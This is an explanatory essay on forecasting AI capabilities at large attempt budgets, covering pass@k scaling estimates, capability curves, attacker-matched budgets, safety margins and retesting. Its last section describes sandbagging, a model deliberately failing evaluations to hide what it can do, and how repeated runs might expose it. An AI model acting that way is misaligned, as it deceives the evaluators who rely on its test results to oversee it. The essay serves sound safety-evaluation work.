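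Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied a different problem, in which someone makes many attempts at the same task. The common method is to measure success for small numbers of attempts and extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They show that this can fail badly because the points on the line all come from the same samples, which makes their errors correlated, and because the pattern at small budgets may not hold at large ones.

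For example, suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k tries is:

0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1

The model soon solves most of the tasks, but a small group is very hard. After ten tries, 17% of the tasks remain unsolved. A straight line through the results for one and ten tries predicts that only 0.08% will be unsolved after 10,000 tries, but the true figure is 4%, about 50 times as many. In other cases, the error could go the other way, and the prediction would understate a dangerous capability.

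Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 that includes the even spread discussed earlier. They choose the curve that best fits how often the model succeeded on each task, then use it to calculate the expected score for any number of tries. They also devote more of their samples to the hardest tasks, since easy ones give almost no information about what happens at large budgets.

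The researchers checked their predictions against 10,000 real attempts per task in mathematics, programming and a set of harmful requests. Their method came closest to the true scores. The straight-line method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method that also modeled the spread of difficulty consistently underestimated success at large budgets.

Their results don't cover the cases that worry evaluators most. They had too few samples to measure success rates below one in 10,000, while leading AI companies may need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts. The method also assumes that every attempt is independent, which excludes attackers who adjust their requests after each refusal and coding agents that learn from error messages. AISI argues that evaluators may need ways to predict the results of long runs from shorter, cheaper ones. A forecast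 based on many separate attempts cannot make that prediction for a network attack that takes at least 30 million tokens of continuous work.

### Choosing between the remedies

Evaluators should at least report a capability curve, so that readers can look up the result for whichever attacker concerns them. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing models at the same budgets. AISI wants evaluators to disclose every limit on tokens, turns, cost and time, which not all do.

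Evaluators should report the slope at the end of a score curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare the scores at the full budget and at half of it, and call further growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 70% to 71% over that last doubling equals 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so it counts as continued growth. On the security puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Evaluators should also consider why a curve flattens. On AISI's network exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving apparently because it could get no further, while Mythos Preview leveled off after completing most of the steps.

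Evaluators also need budgets matched to particular actors, because a curve doesn't show which point on it matters. At $10 per try, someone with $1,000 can make 100 tries, and a team with $1 million can make 100,000. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the first needs a model that succeeds about once in 44 tries, while the second needs one that succeeds only about once in 43,000. The evaluator should also match the attacker's feedback and expertise, since extra tries help little if the attacker cannot recognize a right answer.

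Testing a model as thoroughly as a well-funded attacker would can cost more than the attack itself. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a task is below one in 43,000, an evaluator would need to see about 130,000 tries without a success, which at $10 each would cost $1.3 million. For the largest budgets, evaluators will therefore have to rely partly on forecasts and add a safety margin for forecasting errors.

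Evaluators should express this margin as a multiple of the budget, because a margin in percentage points can look safer than it is. In AISI's illustration, the score rises from 5% to 30% as the budget grows 25-fold. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, it adds about 5.4, so a ten-point margin would cover only a 3.6-fold increase in budget. If costs fall fourfold a year, attackers could afford that increase after about 11 months without spending more money.

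Because costs fall, developers should also repeat their tests. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months, which would be often enough to keep up with falling costs if each report included new tests at the budgets that had become affordable. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can respond to a new result by adding safeguards or restricting access. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a new test can only warn potential victims. Developers should therefore use larger budgets and wider margins before releasing a model's weights than before offering it through a monitored service.

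All these remedies assume that the model is trying to succeed. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to perform very differently in an evaluation than in real conditions. Suppose a model could complete an attack half the time but deliberately fails every test. Its capability curve will stay at zero, and forecasts based on its results will be far too low. Neither matching the test budget to the attacker's nor retesting at lower prices will reveal the capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize they are being evaluated more often than the company believes.

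OpenAI's answer to sandbagging is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. That bound can't rest only on the model's own test scores. It might have to come from similar models, or from tasks where the model has no apparent reason to hold back.

Many runs may expose a model that sandbags imperfectly. If the model in the example does not sandbag in one run out of 100, it will succeed in about one run out of 200, and 600 runs will almost certainly include a success. But an evaluator who attributed this success to ordinary luck would estimate the cost of a successful attack at about $2,000, when an attacker would pay $20 if the model did not sandbag.
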